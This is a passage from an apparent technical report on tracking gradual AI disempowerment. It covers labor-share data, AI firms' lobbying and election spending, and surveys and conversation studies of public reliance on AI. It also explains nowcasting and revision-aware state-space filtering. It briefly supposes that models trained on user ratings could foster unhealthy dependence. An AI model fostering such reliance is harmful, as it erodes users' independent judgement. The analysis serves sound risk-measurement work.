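The consequences for the coupling strength are worse. The model estimates $k$ from the new loss minus nine-tenths of the old loss. Suppose that the published share is 0.4 points too low in a single quarter. The apparent effect of political pull is then 0.4 points too high in that quarter and 0.36 points too low in the next, so the two errors nearly cancel. If the share is 0.4 points too low in every quarter, the apparent effect is always too high by

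$$0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.04$$

With a pull of 2, this raises the estimate of $k$ by 0.02, regardless of how many quarters are used. The target precision in the earlier calculation was also 0.02, so a filter that treated the errors as independent would eventually report that precision while being off by one standard deviation.

Measuring the baseline $s_0$ in the same vintage as the current data partly corrects the problem, because a shift that affects both cancels out. This works only if the revision reaches back to the baseline period, and most annual updates would not reach a baseline from the 2010s. The alternative is to add the shared error to the filter as a slowly changing unknown, but the filter must then estimate one more quantity from the same data.

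### Disputes over what to count

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the decline in the published share to the way statisticians impute the labor income of the self-employed. An alternative is to assume that proprietors' income divides between labor and capital as income does in the rest of the economy, which gives

$$s = \frac{C}{Y - I_p}$$

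where $I_p$ is proprietors' income. With $C = 49$ and $I_p = 9$, the share would be 53.8% instead of the 52.9% in the earlier example. A constant difference of this kind would do little harm, since the baseline would absorb it. The trouble comes when the difference changes over time, because the filter then attributes the change to society.

Restricting the measure to corporations avoids most of the imputation. The nonfinancial corporate sector excludes unincorporated businesses and produces about 51% of GDP. In data from January 2026, FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* showed the sector's employee labor share falling by 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2025. The March data imply a 1.4% fall for the whole business sector over the same year. By August that fall had been revised to 0.7%, which removes the apparent difference between the sectors unless the corporate figure was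 also revised. The corporate measure has its own weakness, since owners who work in their own companies can often choose, partly for tax reasons, whether to take their income as salary or profit.

Employee compensation across the whole economy fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 with a share below half. This measure excludes the labor income of the self-employed, so it falls when a worker leaves a payroll to freelance. It also includes government, where compensation makes up most of measured output, and the imputed rent of homeowners, which counts entirely as capital income. The 49.6% and the 53.0% for nonfarm business therefore measure different quantities, and averaging them would make no sense.

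Housing has affected long-run comparisons of the labor share. Rognlie (2015) found in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* that the long-term increase in capital's share of income net of depreciation came from housing. Rising rents may well matter for inequality, but they are a separate concern from AI firms replacing workers. The BLS measure avoids the largest part of this problem by leaving out owner-occupied homes.

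Depreciation could matter more as companies invest in AI. The published labor share is gross, so its denominator includes the money needed to replace worn-out or obsolete equipment. Suppose labor receives 53 of 100 dollars and depreciation takes 15. Labor's share of net income is then $53/85 = 62.4\%$. If labor's part falls to 52 while depreciation rises to 17, the gross share drops by a point, but the net share rises to $52/83 = 62.7\%$. Servers and software lose value quickly, so a boom in data center construction could produce this pattern. In the two-variable model, lost wages can fund lobbying but money spent on replacing servers cannot, which is an argument for using the net share in the equation for pull. The gross share is easier to defend as a measure of how much production depends on workers.

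The accounting of intangible capital may matter most for the historical trend. US statisticians used to count software and research as current expenses and now count them as investment. The change adds to measured output, and the accounts assign the added income to capital. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) found that this treatment explains the entire decline of the US labor share. The decline is still real, because someone owns the software. But the result depends on assigning all of the added income to capital, and some of it arguably rewards researchers and engineers who are paid partly in shares. Spending by AI firms on research and software raises the same question.

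As with the index of political pull, a modeler has to choose one definition and keep it. The corporate and whole-economy measures are still useful for checking how much an estimate of $k$ depends on the definition, by re-estimating it with each of them in place of the nonfarm share.

### Rival causes, and the case for a contribution from AI

The labor share was falling long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so generative AI cannot explain the decline up to then. Elsby and colleagues considered the offshoring of labor-intensive production the leading explanation for the decline up to the early 2010s. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributed about half of the worldwide decline to cheaper investment goods, which encouraged firms to replace workers with machines. Other economists emphasize market power or weaker unions. *Perspectives on the Labor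 Share* (Karabarbounis, 2024) found that by 2022 the US share had reached its lowest level since the Great Depression.

The timing of the recent fall does fit AI. In the August data, the business sector's labor share was roughly flat during 2024 and fell by about 3% from the end of 2024 to the middle of 2026. Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters in *US third-quarter productivity growth unrevised at 4.9%* that a boom in AI spending had probably fueled the rapid productivity growth of late 2025, while hiring slowed. This is evidence about investment in AI more than about AI doing people's work, which is the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe.

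Indeed Hiring Lab offers a more ordinary explanation for the productivity gains, which is that firms hired heavily around 2022, output per hour fell, and growth since then has reversed the slump. The BLS figures are compatible with this. Productivity fell 1.5% in 2022, then rose 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and about 2.2% in 2025, so the strongest year came before the recent drop in the labor share. As of September 2026, growth had averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as the average since 1947. The Productivity Institute describes AI adoption as limited but rising, with early signs of long-term benefits, especially in large firms.

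Splitting the change in the labor share into its parts gives a more direct test. The share rises with hourly compensation and falls with productivity and output prices. These are the August figures for nonfarm business, as annual rates in percent, with the last column calculated from unrounded relationships between the published rates:

| Quarter | Hourly compensation | Productivity | Output prices | Labor share |
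|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.1 | −3.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 3.3 | −1.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | −3.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.0 | −5.3 |

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, one would expect output to grow much faster than hours worked, raising productivity growth. The third quarter of 2025 fits that pattern. But the two largest falls in the labor share came in the first half of 2026, when productivity grew slowly and prices rose much faster than pay. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose at an annual rate of 43% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of those profits may have gone to companies selling chips and computing power, which would be a different kind of AI effect, but the aggregate figures cannot show how much.

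The two-variable model has no term for prices, although inflation may largely explain the 0.7-point drop in the second quarter of 2026. Given that drop, a starting loss of zero and the same prior and pull as before, the estimate of $k$ would rise from 0.10 to 0.15, and the probability that the loop is past its threshold would rise from 16% to 29%.

Later data should help to separate the explanations. If the labor share fell only because prices rose faster than pay, it should recover as wages catch up, since employers adjust them with a delay. Displacement by AI would not produce that recovery. In the third quarter of 2026, real hourly compensation rose at an annual rate of 1.1%, productivity at 3.6% and hours at only 0.1%, and the labor share still set a record low. This is closer to the pattern expected from displacement, but it is a preliminary figure for one quarter, and the second quarter's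 productivity growth has already been revised from 1.4% to 2.1%.

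## Lobbying by AI firms and public reliance on AI as observations

Federal lobbying reports are the obvious candidate for the second series that would separate $k$ from $m$, because companies file them every quarter. Public reliance on AI for information, the third state in a fuller model, has no comparable official series. Surveys and usage data measure several different things that are all called reliance. Both indicators can be calculated fairly precisely, and most of the error comes from the difference between what they measure and the state each is meant to represent.

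### What a lobbying report records

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists reports to Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. In each report, such as Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, the company gives a good-faith estimate of its lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000. It also names its lobbyists and lists the issues and bills they worked on and the parts of government they contacted.

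Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported record lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae. The table gives their reported expenses in millions of dollars, and asterisks mark values derived from other published figures.

| Company | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.29 | 1.40* | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20* | 1.53 |
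| Total | 3.87* | 4.57* | 5.79* |

Companies sometimes correct their lobbying reports, but the only correction in Anthropic's recent record was a change of about 1%. Anthropic amended its figure for the second quarter of 2025 from $910,000 to $920,000, according to Legilist, a site that republishes the filings. By comparison, the first release of the labor share is much less reliable relative to how much the share changes from quarter to quarter.

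The amounts are harder to compare across companies, because each company may choose how to count. Method A follows the Act's definitions, which cover contacts with Congress and federal officials. Method C follows section 162(e) of the tax code, which defines the lobbying costs a business cannot deduct. The tax definition includes attempts to influence state legislation and the general public, but it covers fewer executive branch officials. In their first-quarter reports, Nvidia (2026) used method C and Anthropic (2026) used method A. Spending on a campaign against a California state bill would therefore raise Nvidia's figure but not Anthropic's. Meetings with Commerce Department officials below the top ranks could raise only Anthropic's.

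Sources disagree even on the total for three companies. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts it at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Accounting methods can't explain the gap, although Infobae attributes it to them, because they affect what goes into each figure and not how the figures add up. The watchdog may have added amounts from the reports that outside lobbying firms file about their clients. If so, it may have counted some money twice, because a company's own total should already include what it pays such firms. The growth rates also differ, with spending up 23% over the quarter by the watchdog's count and 27% by the companies' own.

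The choice of companies matters more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than the other three companies combined (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the third quarter of 2023, Meta spent $5.1 million and Anthropic, in its first year as a registered lobbying client, spent at least $50,000 (Axios, 2023, *Tech lobbying watch*). Over the next three years, Meta's spending rose by 16% and Anthropic's rose about fortyfold. An index of specialized AI companies would show pull rising sharply, while one dominated by Meta would barely change. A fixed list of companies misses newcomers, but adding them makes pull appear to jump each time.

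Counting all lobbying about AI would be worse, because it would include spending that may well reduce AI firms' influence. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Clients with an interest in AI policy have included the recording industry, which wants to protect its copyrights, and AARP, the retirees' organization, which has lobbied on age discrimination by AI hiring tools.

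### Why spending is not influence

A declared expense does not show that a bill passed or that a company received favorable treatment (Exame, 2026), and a report can list a bill without showing whether the company supported it. The reports also give one total for all issues, and a company could double its spending to fight export controls without any effect on wages. Anthropic's second-quarter report covers seven issue areas, from export controls to health care, and only labor bears directly on the coupling $k$. Under labor, the report lists three bills, including the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, but it does not show how much of the $1.97 million went to them. Nvidia's first-quarter report is mostly about chips, trade and energy.

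It is also unclear whether higher spending means more influence. A company has more reason to lobby when it is under threat than when it already gets what it wants. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists rules on the release of new models among the main subjects of lobbying, after the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June. Anthropic's spending rose 26% that quarter. The Project On Government Oversight notes that Congress has at least 99 AI bills before it, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. Some of the increase in spending therefore probably reflects a weak political position.

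The two-variable model shows how much damage a wrong reading could do. By the watchdog's count, the three companies spent 61% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Suppose that the modeler treats spending as pull, sets pull in the earlier quarter to one unit, and takes the labor share to have been 1.5 points below its baseline throughout. (The 1.5 points are invented.) The model's value for pull after four quarters is

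$$p(4) = 0.8^4 + 1.5\,m\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3) = 0.41 + 4.43\,m$$

To reach 1.61, $m$ would have to be 0.27 instead of 0.1. The loop runs away when $km$ exceeds 0.02, so the threshold for $k$ would fall from 0.2 to 0.07. With the prior for $k$ unchanged, the probability that the loop is past its threshold would rise from 16% to 60%, even though nobody had learned anything about wages. If the companies had spent more only because Congress was threatening them, the whole increase would be an error.

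A better observation model includes the threat:

$$y_p(t) = c\,p(t) + h\,r(t) + v_p(t)$$

Here $r$ is regulatory pressure, for example the number of restrictive bills under active consideration, and $h$ is how much the companies spend in response to each unit of it. This only partly solves the problem, because a strong lobby may keep restrictive bills from being introduced, so $r$ also depends on $p$.

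### Money that the lobbying series misses

Lobbying expenses exclude election spending, which has been far larger. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of it went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The rest went to groups that don't disclose their donors. By comparison, Project On Government Oversight counts about $37 million in federal lobbying by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI since the start of 2024.

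A single donation can far exceed what a company spends on lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported a $20 million gift to the political group Public First in February, three and a half times what Anthropic reported for lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Donations by individuals never appear in a company's accounts. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reported that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. OpenAI reported $3.75 million of lobbying over the same nine months.

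Adding election money to lobbying money would not give a usable index, because the donors are on opposite sides. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The total is at least $117 million, but the difference is about $9 million in favor of stricter regulation. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary there in which Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

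Election results do not measure influence well either. Of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won and two were in races still undecided, while 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Some of the money may even have reduced the industry's influence. Bores told Sledge that the campaign against him had drawn more attention to AI as an issue, and Miller and colleagues describe Democrats who won in November by running against the technology industry. Jedlička argues that models leave out this kind of backlash.

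Sledge's analysis also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group alleges breaks disclosure rules. Companies can also lobby through trade associations, an older and entirely legal route. Nvidia says it belongs to groups including the Information Technology Industry Council and TechNet. Such groups lobby for all their members and file their own reports, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lobbying served any one company.

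If companies moved half of their political spending out of the reported series, it would affect a filter in the same way as changing the unit of pull partway through. Suppose true pull is 2 and $k$ is 0.15, so pull removes 0.3 points from the labor share each quarter. With a recorded pull of 1, the data would fit $k = 0.30$. A filter that held $m$ at 0.1 would eventually wrongly show that the loop had passed its threshold of 0.2. A filter that also re-estimated $m$ would in time halve it and recover the correct product $km$, but its estimates would be misleading until then.

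### Closer measures of political pull

Policy outcomes are a more direct measure of AI firms' influence than lobbying spending is. A modeler could list the bills on which AI firms have taken public positions and record how often Congress did what they wanted. Most bills fail anyway, so a company that opposes one usually gets the result it wants without any effort. To account for this, the modeler could compare these bills with similar ones on which the firms took no position. Influence on executive action is harder to measure. Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, reports that OpenAI backed and collaborated on an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order lets companies voluntarily submit models for a cybersecurity evaluation of up to 30 days before release. OpenAI may have shaped the order or only endorsed something the White House wanted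 to do anyway.

Personnel records are easier to use. The lobbying form has a field for lobbyists' earlier government posts. Nvidia's first-quarter report lists such posts for four of its five lobbyists, and Anthropic's lists them for three of seven, all three new to its reports that quarter. Moves from AI firms into government jobs are probably a better sign of pull, because the government has to choose the people it hires. Public contracts have the advantage of dates and dollar values. A large contract might simply reflect a good product, but it could still increase pull, because a government may find it harder to regulate a supplier it depends on.

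None of these would replace lobbying data. Each could enter a filter as a separate observation of the same hidden $p$, with its own error. They would help most where their errors have different causes.

### Four meanings of reliance

Someone who has tried a chatbot once does not necessarily rely on AI. A person might also use it every week for information, trust it more than other sources, or be unable to manage without it. Being unable to manage without AI matters most to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, because people who merely prefer AI can stop using it. Data on this dependence are also the scarcest.

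The best regular survey is the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report (2026), for which YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. It asks which sources people used for news in the past week. The share naming AI chatbots rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026 (Reuters Institute, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026), but only 1% called AI their main source. News is a small part of what people use AI for. In an earlier Reuters Institute survey of six countries, 34% used generative AI every week for any purpose.

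The measured level of reliance on AI depends heavily on which survey answers the modeler counts as reliance. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how often they got news from AI chatbots. Two percent said often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. Reliance was therefore 2% if only "often" counts, 9% if "sometimes" is included, and 25% if "rarely" is included too.

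For a 10% share and 2,000 respondents chosen by simple random sampling, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{2000}} \approx 0.0067$$

or only 0.7 points. The relative error grows as the definition becomes stricter. For the 1% who call AI their main source, the standard error is 0.2 points, about a fifth of the figure itself, compared with a fifteenth for weekly use. A doubling from 1% to 2% in one country would be about 2.6 standard errors of the change, which is detectable, but a rise to 1.5% would not be.

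Surveys have other errors that a larger sample does not reduce. YouGov recruits from online panels, which leave out people who are rarely online. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember what they did or give the answers they think are respectable. These errors probably recur every year, so they distort the measured level of reliance more than its trend. Search engines now show AI-generated summaries to people who never open a chatbot, which can distort the trend too. If someone stops using a chatbot because the search page already gives an AI answer, measured reliance falls while actual reliance stays the same.

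The global average can also hide differences between countries. Press Gazette notes that use of chatbots for news did not rise in the United States or the United Kingdom in 2026, so the global increase came from elsewhere. A model that uses the American labor share and American lobbying reports should also use the American figure for reliance.

Trust is a separate quantity. Worldwide, 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots for news the figure is 44%, and among everyone else it is 17%. Since users are only a tenth of the sample, these are consistent:

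$$0.1 \times 44 + 0.9 \times 17 = 19.7$$

If use doubled to 20% and the two groups kept the same levels of trust, overall trust would rise only to 22.4%. But the survey doesn't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them, which would make trust an early sign of reliance, or come to trust them through use, which would create a feedback loop between trust and reliance.

How people use chatbot answers may be more informative than whether they say they trust them. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4%, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. A third of chatbot news users asked the chatbot to judge whether a news source was reliable. This is arguably deeper reliance than reading a summary, because they also depend on the chatbot to check the source.

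### What conversations reveal about dependence

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of disempowerment in conversations with the chatbot Claude, provides the most direct evidence on people who cannot manage without AI. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small language model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. The reliance scale runs from people who treat AI as one tool among many to those who say they cannot get through the day without it.

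Severe cases were rare. The study found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300, and severe reliance was less common than that but appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment varied widely by subject, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

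Most of these figures describe potential harm. The researchers usually could not observe what people did after a conversation. They did find signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they regard as a lower bound.

Sampling error is negligible here, because the 0.076% corresponds to roughly 1,100 conversations, a count that would vary by about 3% by chance. Classification error could be much larger. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. If the model wrongly rated 3 in 10,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would make up about 40% of the reported rate.

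These rates would have further problems as a regular indicator. The study counts conversations, so someone who talks to Claude all day counts many times, and a single transcript may not reveal how dependent a person is. If software's share of conversations rose from about 40% to 60% with no change in anyone's behavior, the overall rate of disempowerment potential could fall by up to a third. The data also come from one company's users, who may differ from the public.

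The study reports an increase between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations on which users chose to leave feedback, but the researchers say a change in who gave feedback could explain it. In the same data, users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. If companies train their models to earn such ratings, reliance could become self-reinforcing, and a model of society would need a term for this effect.

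AI companies can also publish usage data selectively. They decide which conversations outsiders may analyze, which model rates them and whether to repeat the analysis. A company that expected regulators to act on the severe rate could lower it by changing the rating instructions, without changing anything for users. For the series to be usable, the old classifier would have to keep running alongside any new one.

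### When the question changes

Survey estimates of AI use can depend heavily on how the question defines it. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. In November 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. Most of the rise came from the new wording, because a company that used AI only for marketing or accounts could now answer yes.

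Suppose a filter forecasts 10% with a standard deviation of 1 point, receives an observation of 18%, and accounts only for a sampling error of 0.7 points. Its gain is $1/(1 + 0.49) = 0.67$, so it raises its estimate to 15.4%. Its reported uncertainty shrinks even though the innovation is more than six times the expected size.

This can be fixed by treating the two questions as separate series and estimating the offset between them. Asking the same firms both questions for a few months would measure the offset directly. Without that overlap, the modeler can give the offset a wide prior, so that the first reading under the new wording mostly updates the estimate of the offset rather than that of AI use. Surveys of public reliance will need the same treatment because their questions have to change as the products do. For example, a 2025 question about chatbots already does not cover the AI answers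 on search pages.

### Comparing the three indicators

The ratings below are judgments, and they apply to the United States.

| | Labor share | Lobbying reports | Surveys of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Quarterly | Quarterly | Mostly yearly |
| **Error** | About 0.4 points in a first release, partly shared across years | About 1% in the dollar amount, but large and unknown as a measure of pull | About 0.7 points from sampling, plus larger errors from wording and self-report |
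| **Lag** | About five weeks, with revisions for years | 20 days, with small amendments | Several months |
| **Resistance to gaming** | High, because it draws on accounts from the whole economy | Low, because money can move to other channels | Moderate for independent surveys, low for companies' own usage data |
| **Coupling it informs** | The product $km$ alone, and $k$ if pull is known | $m$, and so the separation of $k$ from $m$ | The couplings between reliance and the other two states |

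## Combining indicators that arrive late, at different intervals and with revisions

In mid-October, an analyst of the US economy has earnings and employment data up to September but labor share figures only up to June. Third-quarter lobbying reports are not due until the 20th, and the latest large survey of public reliance on AI may be many months old. Economists call the uneven end of such a dataset the ragged edge.

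Nowcasting estimates the present, the recent past and the very near future from indicators that arrive late, at different intervals and with revisions. Of the methods already in use, it is the closest to what a model of AI's effects would need. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) explains that central banks use it mainly to estimate GDP, because the first official US figure comes out about a month after the quarter ends.

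### Many series and a few hidden factors

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, developed a model that many central banks have since adapted. They wanted to use about 200 monthly series on the US economy, but a regression of GDP growth on all of them would have had more coefficients than there were quarters of data. Most of the series rise and fall together, so the model explains them with two hidden factors. For series $i$ in month $t$,

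$$x_{i,t} = \mu_i + \lambda_{i1}f_{1,t} + \lambda_{i2}f_{2,t} + \xi_{i,t}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average of the series, the loadings $\lambda$ measure how strongly it responds to each factor, and $\xi$ is movement peculiar to that series. The factors follow their own equation from month to month:

$$f_t = A f_{t-1} + B u_t$$

where $u_t$ is random shocks. This is a state-space model, with the factors as states.

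To estimate the model, the analyst first cuts the dataset off at the last month with data for every series, extracts the factors by principal components (the weighted averages that capture most of the common movement), and estimates the loadings and $A$ by regression. A Kalman smoother, which also uses later data to improve estimates of earlier months, then re-estimates the factors from the whole dataset, including the ragged edge. A regression of GDP growth on the factors gives the nowcast.

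In a test on 1995–2004, the nowcast was less accurate than a forecast of constant growth during the first month of a quarter, but became more accurate once the second month's employment report arrived. The Philadelphia Fed's survey of manufacturers improved the estimate a great deal because it was the first release about the current month, while industrial production added almost nothing because it came later. If two series contain the same information, only the first to arrive affects the nowcast, so an indicator's influence is a poor guide to how good a measure it is.

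The method relies on many series so that their individual errors average out. Bańbura and colleagues cite simulations in which a handful is enough, but even a handful may be hard to find for measuring the political influence of AI firms.

### Missing readings and quarterly figures

Giannone and colleagues handle a missing entry by setting its error variance to infinity. In the one-variable filter from the first section, raising the reading's error variance from 0.16 to 16 would reduce the gain from 0.5 to about 0.01. With an infinite error variance the gain is zero, so the filter leaves the forecast unchanged and carries its uncertainty over to the next month. In practice, software deletes the missing entry's row from the update.

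Quarterly data can then enter a monthly model as a series with two out of every three entries missing. The observation model has to reflect how each figure relates to the monthly states:

- The quarterly labor share is roughly the average of three monthly shares, $(s_1+s_2+s_3)/3$.
- Lobbying expenditure is the sum of three months of spending.
- A survey that asks what people did last week is a reading for one month, with the other eleven missing.

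Suppose that the forecasts for the three monthly labor shares each have a variance of 0.16 and that their errors are independent. The variance of their average and its covariance with each month are both 0.053. If the published quarterly figure has an error variance of 0.16, the gain for each month is $0.053/0.213 = 0.25$, and a figure 0.6 points below forecast lowers each monthly estimate by 0.15 points. If all three months shared the same forecast error, the gain would be 0.5 and each estimate would fall by 0.3 points.

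Growth rates need different weights, because quarterly growth compares one three-month average with the previous one. Bańbura and colleagues use an approximation that Mariano and Murasawa published in 2003. With $g_t$ as growth in the last month of the quarter, quarterly growth is about

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(g_t + 2g_{t-1} + 3g_{t-2} + 2g_{t-3} + g_{t-4}\right)$$

Growth in the quarter's first month, $g_{t-2}$, has the largest weight because it raises the level in all three months. A one-off rise of 0.3% in that month adds 0.3 percentage points to the quarter's growth. The same rise in the last month adds 0.1 points to that quarter's growth and 0.2 points to the next quarter's.

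A modeler who switches the two-variable model from quarterly to monthly steps must also convert its parameters. Persistence of 0.9 and 0.8 per quarter becomes about 0.965 and 0.928 per month. The loop then runs away when $km$ exceeds $0.0345 \times 0.0717 \approx 0.0025$, instead of 0.02. Keeping the old threshold with monthly couplings would make many runaway loops look stable.

### When a regression is enough

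Mixed-data sampling regression, or MIDAS, predicts the quarterly figure directly from monthly or daily data. With one predictor $x$ it has the form

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta \sum_{m=1}^{M} \gamma_m\, x_{t-m} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \gamma_m = \frac{e^{\theta_1 m + \theta_2 m^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\theta_1 j + \theta_2 j^2}}$$

Two numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, determine all the weights, however many months or days the regression covers. With $\theta_1 = -0.69$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and three months, the weights are about 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, starting with the most recent month. An older approach, the bridge equation, fills in missing months with a separate forecast and averages the monthly series over the quarter.

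MIDAS is the better choice for someone who only wants to predict the next labor share figure from one or two monthly series. It needs no equation for how those series evolve, so it avoids the errors that a wrong equation would introduce. But it can include only a few predictors. Its coefficients also depend on how much of the quarter's data is out, so the analyst has to estimate a separate regression for each stage of the quarter. And it doesn't forecast the incoming indicators, so there are no innovations to learn from. A state-space model is better when many series arrive at different times, or when the analyst wants to estimate hidden states and the couplings between them.

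More frequent data do not always help. Bańbura and colleagues found that daily financial data did not make their GDP nowcast more precise.

### How a release moves the estimate

Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets*, derived the relation between a new release and the resulting change in the forecast. If several figures $y_j$ come out together, the change is

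$$\text{new estimate} - \text{old estimate} = \sum_j \delta_j\,(y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's forecast of each figure and $\delta_j$ is its weight. For a single release, the weight is the familiar gain, the covariance between the target and the surprise divided by the variance of the surprise.

Suppose the estimate of the labor share is 53.00% and monthly earnings growth is 0.2 points above the model's forecast. If the covariance is 0.012 and the variance is 0.04, the weight is 0.3, and the estimate rises by $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ to 53.06%. If price growth, with a weight of −0.5, were released at the same time and was 0.1 points above forecast, the two surprises together would raise the estimate only to 53.01%. A release that matches the forecast leaves the estimate unchanged, even if the figure is unusually high or low.

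The New York Fed publishes this breakdown every week for its Staff Nowcast of GDP growth. In early July 2023, the estimate fell by 0.6 percentage points because manufacturing surveys and trade data were weaker than the model had forecast, according to Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog. For a model of AI's effects, a similar breakdown would let critics see whether lobbying reports, government contracts or other data had raised an estimate of political influence.

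The formula assumes that new data only add to the old. Real releases also revise earlier figures, and these revisions need their own model.

### Revisions as noise or news

Economists have two simple explanations for why a first figure differs from the final one. The first figure may be the truth plus an unrelated error, which they call noise, as when a small sample happens to include too many high earners. Or it may be the best possible forecast from the agency's incomplete records, in which case the later revision is news, or information that nobody had when the first figure came out.

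Write $y$ for the first figure, $x$ for the truth, $v$ for noise and $n$ for news. Then

$$\text{noise: } y = x + v \qquad\qquad \text{news: } x = y + n$$

In the noise case, $v$ is unrelated to the truth, so first figures vary more than final ones, and an unusually high first figure tends to be revised down. In the news case, $n$ is unrelated to the first figure, so first figures vary less than final ones and can't be used to predict the revision.

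Mankiw and Shapiro proposed a test based on these differences in 1986. Revisions should be uncorrelated with the first figures if they are news, and with the final figures if they are noise. Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that revisions to US output growth were mostly news. For the three labor share revisions discussed earlier, the correlation is about −0.02 with the first figures and 0.63 with the revised ones. That looks more like news, but three revisions are too few to be sure, and a serious test would use changes in the share over decades.

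How far the filter should move toward a published figure depends on whether that figure is a noisy measurement or an efficient forecast. In the first worked example, treating the published 52.9% as noisy gave an estimate of 53.2%, halfway between that figure and the model's forecast. If the published figure were instead an efficient forecast that already used all the information in the model, the gain would be one and the estimate would be 52.9%. An agency's figure probably falls somewhere between these two cases, partly because the model uses information that statisticians don't use to estimate wages, such as lobbying reports.

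Jacobs and van Norden, in *Modeling Data Revisions* (2011), allow for both kinds of error. Their state-space model treats each published version of a figure as a separate observation of the same hidden value:

$$y_t^{(j)} = x_t + \nu_t^{(j)} + \zeta_t^{(j)}$$

Here $y_t^{(j)}$ is the $j$th figure published for quarter $t$, $\nu$ is the news error and $\zeta$ is the noise. The news error is correlated with the true value because it consists of shocks to the economy that the agency has not yet detected. It shrinks as later releases include them. The model can also let errors spill over between neighboring quarters, which matters for the labor share because annual updates often shift several years together. The drawback is that the model has more parameters, which an analyst can estimate only from a long record of old releases.

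Giannone and colleagues expect revisions to do little harm to their factors as long as the revisions to different series are only weakly related. That is reasonable with 200 series, but much less so for a model in which one labor share series supplies most of the information about $k$.

### Storing the vintages

Reproducing an old run requires the figures as they stood on the day of the run. Bassellier (2022) gives the example of an index whose value for the first quarter of 2000 is 100 in the January vintage, 101 in February and 99 from March on. Someone repeating a mid-February run has to use 101, not the revised 99.

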